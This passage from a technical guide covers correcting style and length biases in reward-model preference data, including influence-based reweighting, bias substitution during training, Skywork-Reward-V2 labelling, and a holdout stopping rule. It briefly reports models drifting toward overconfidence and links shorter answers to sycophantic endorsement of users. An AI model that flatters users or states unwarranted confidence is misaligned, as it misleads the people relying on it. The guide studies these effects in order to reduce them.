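Adding pairs whose responses are equal in quality can do harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that tied pairs lowered ordinary DPO's performance on translation and summarization. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a possible outcome didn't have this problem.

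### Choosing weights by their effect on the reward model

The weights of 0.67 and 2.5 depend only on which response is longer. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead choose a weight for each pair by estimating how the pair affects the trained reward model's errors.

They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference collection. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well. For each training pair, they measured how its loss covaried across these versions with the losses on the easy, normal and hard comparisons of RM-Bench. If versions with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on those comparisons.

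These estimates form a matrix χ with a row for each of the three RM-Bench losses and a column for each training pair. The researchers specified the changes they wanted as a target, (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on easy comparisons and lower losses on normal and hard ones. The weight of pair j is

1 + α × (χ⁺ × target)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the correction and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in weights that should produce the target. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

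| RM-Bench comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

By the rough formula used earlier to compare two reward models, the effect of a richer style, d, fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while the effect of being correct, c, fell only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50. The correction made the reward model less dependent on style but no better at recognizing correct answers. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

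The gain in accuracy on hard comparisons was also uneven, at 36 points in chat but only 0.3 in code. For harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. The longer response was usually better for a good reason, but these pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss on harmless requests from 44.1 to 13.3 points and slightly increased the overall gain on hard comparisons.

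A simpler scheme that set weights by length alone overcorrected, making accuracy higher on hard comparisons than on easy ones, and reduced RewardBench 2 accuracy much more. A more detailed target, with separate losses for five types of prompt, almost eliminated the damage on harmless requests. But its gain on hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

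Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and α, so neither result comes from a fully independent test. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 processors, which many builders couldn't afford. The weights did transfer to other sizes of Gemma 2, with gains on hard comparisons of 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model, but the gain for Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points.

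A builder with a smaller budget can still apply the lesson from the refusals. Before training, it's worth reading the pairs whose weights a scheme reduces most and checking whether the style difference was part of what made the chosen response better.

### When one correction strengthens another bias

Correcting one feature can strengthen a different cue in the data. Suppose the chosen response sounds more confident in half of the 8,200 pairs where the longer response won, and in 80% of the 1,800 pairs where the shorter one won, because leaving out hedges also makes a response shorter. Before the correction, the more confident response wins 55.4% of all pairs. After the builder drops or reweights pairs so that the longer response wins 55% of the time, the more confident response wins 0.55 × 50% + 0.45 × 80% = 63.5%.

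*Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, describes a related problem that appears only when a policy trains with the corrected reward model. Removing a reward for one feature can increase the policy's use of another, even if the reward for the second stays the same.

A simplified calculation shows how correcting one mismatch can worsen another. Suppose a reward model gives length and expressed confidence a weight of 0.5 each. In the policy's responses, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5. With the strength of training set to 1, each feature's average changes by its own weight plus the correlation times the other weight. Length and confidence then both rise by 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the builder removes the weight on length, length instead falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5. The reward for length had limited the rise in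 confidence because longer responses tend to sound less confident.

A test on a fixed set of responses would show that the length bias had gone and the weight on confidence was unchanged. It would give the same result for a policy whose responses showed no correlation between the two features. For that policy, confidence would rise by 0.5 both before and after the correction, so the correction would cause no substitution. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or one that overcorrects. This holds even if the test includes every response's true quality. Evaluating what the policy writes before and after the correction can distinguish them, provided the evaluation covers the relevant features.

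The paper's main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The researchers ran each setting four times. The table compares the averages for the 0-point and 8-point penalties.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
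| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a builder who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. It's less clear that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out or recall a fact. The experiment penalized length directly during training, so it doesn't show how often corrections to preference data have the same effect.

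Length may be linked to sycophancy too. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for model and prompt. A correction that favours short answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

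*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested two published corrections on five reward models by selecting the best of several responses. One was the length correction described earlier, which worked across all prompts but not within individual prompts. For one reward model, the selected answers to maths problems became 3.6 points less accurate.

The paper then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference biases. Twelve reported better policy results but did not measure changes in other features, so they could not rule out substitution. Five, including work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on separating length from quality, showed true quality falling in at least one setting. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to establish that a correction fully succeeded, although this doesn't mean that all the corrections failed.

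Balancing length is most likely to harm quality on prompts where people have good reason to prefer longer answers, like the earlier tyre instructions. If the longer answer is better in 62% of how-to pairs, a reward model that can't detect why could always choose the longer one and be wrong only 38% of the time. If the training pairs are balanced so that the longer answer is preferred in only 50%, the model can't learn to use length this way, and its error rate rises to 50%.

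After every correction, the builder should therefore rerun the label classifier on all the measured features and repeat the best-of-N check. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing with at least two different policies and recording correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Combining human and machine labels at scale

Correcting features one by one is unnecessary if better labels solve the problem at its source. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the labels of 40 million preference pairs from public sources with limited human work.

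The researchers began with eight rounds of checking by people and language models, which covered about one million pairs. In each round, annotators verified a small set of pairs, using search engines to check facts and running code where needed. Language models labelled a larger set, and the researchers trained a reward model on it. They tested this model on the human-verified pairs, found the ones it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

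The remaining pairs went through automatic filters that used two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs and the other the best model from the earlier rounds. When the best model's prediction differed from a pair's existing label, language models judged the pair again. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

In a test of one round, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while careful human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison of annotation methods, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had written guidance for each pair and could use outside tools improved it by 3.2. This suggests that human labels are much more useful when annotators check the answers than when they record a first impression. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought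 no improvement over the starting model.

The resulting reward models did well on RM-Bench. The last two columns below show estimates of the effects of correctness (c) and richer style (d), calculated with the same rough formula as before.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
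| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps between normal and hard accuracy to less biased training data, but the formula suggests a different explanation for the two Llama 3.1 8B models. The new model's scores depend far more on correctness than the old model's did, and at least as much on style. It gets hard comparisons right mainly because quality now outweighs style. This is still an improvement, but style could matter again when two answers are close in quality or their errors are hard to detect. The effect of length on its scores also depends on the test, since it penalized verbose answers in the earlier maths comparison.

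The new data alone didn't remove the effect of style either. The 0.6B model, trained on the same 26 million pairs, was still 23 points less accurate on hard comparisons than on normal ones. The tests of human and machine checking measured average benchmark scores, so they don't show which step made the models more resistant to style. The automatic filters could even preserve a style bias. They kept a pair without further checking when the best reward model agreed with its label, even if both favoured the longer answer for no good reason.

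For most builders, this method is useful mainly for choosing which pairs people should check. They can have people check the pairs the reward model gets wrong, especially those where the plainer answer may be better, and use the results to guide the machine labels.

### Deciding when to stop

Each correction gives the builder another chance to overfit to the test data. If the same human-labelled pairs are used to set the length target, train the style classifier and choose between corrections, a good score on them no longer shows that the reward model has improved. The builder should therefore reserve some pairs before taking any measurements, splitting the data by prompt so that no prompt appears in both the working and reserved sets.

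One workable plan is to reserve three blocks of 2,000 pairs, one for each correction the builder is prepared to try. The responses should come from the current policy, and annotators should check them as carefully as those in the Skywork project did. The builder develops a correction using only the working data, then opens one block to compare the corrected reward model with the previous one. A correction passes if

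- overall accuracy improves, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero
- accuracy doesn't fall by more than 5 points on pairs that the longer response won or on pairs that the shorter one won, even at the lower end of the interval.

The builder should set these limits in advance and add similar ones for any type of prompt that matters to the product and has enough pairs. In the invented results below, the two reward models disagree on 300 of the 2,000 pairs.

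| Human choice | Pairs | Only corrected model right | Only previous model right | Change in accuracy (95% interval, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 1,100 | 60 | 80 | −1.8 (−3.9 to 0.3) |
| Shorter response | 900 | 110 | 50 | +6.7 (3.9 to 9.4) |
| All | 2,000 | 170 | 130 | +2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

This correction passes. It would have failed if the corrected model had got 40 more pairs right among those where the shorter response won and 40 fewer right among the others. Overall accuracy would have stayed the same, but the correction would have replaced one kind of error with another.

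Reserved pairs can't rule out substitution by themselves because they are a fixed set of responses. If a correction passes on those pairs, the builder should also reserve several hundred prompts, have the previous and corrected reward models each select the best of 16 policy responses to each prompt, and ask people to compare the two selections. The correction fails if people prefer the previous model's selections, or if confidence, formatting or another untargeted feature changes by more than a limit set in advance.

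The builder stops at the first correction that fails and keeps the last reward model that passed. Adjusting the failed correction and retesting it on the same human-labelled pairs would mean using those pairs for tuning, so any further attempt needs new human-labelled pairs for the test.
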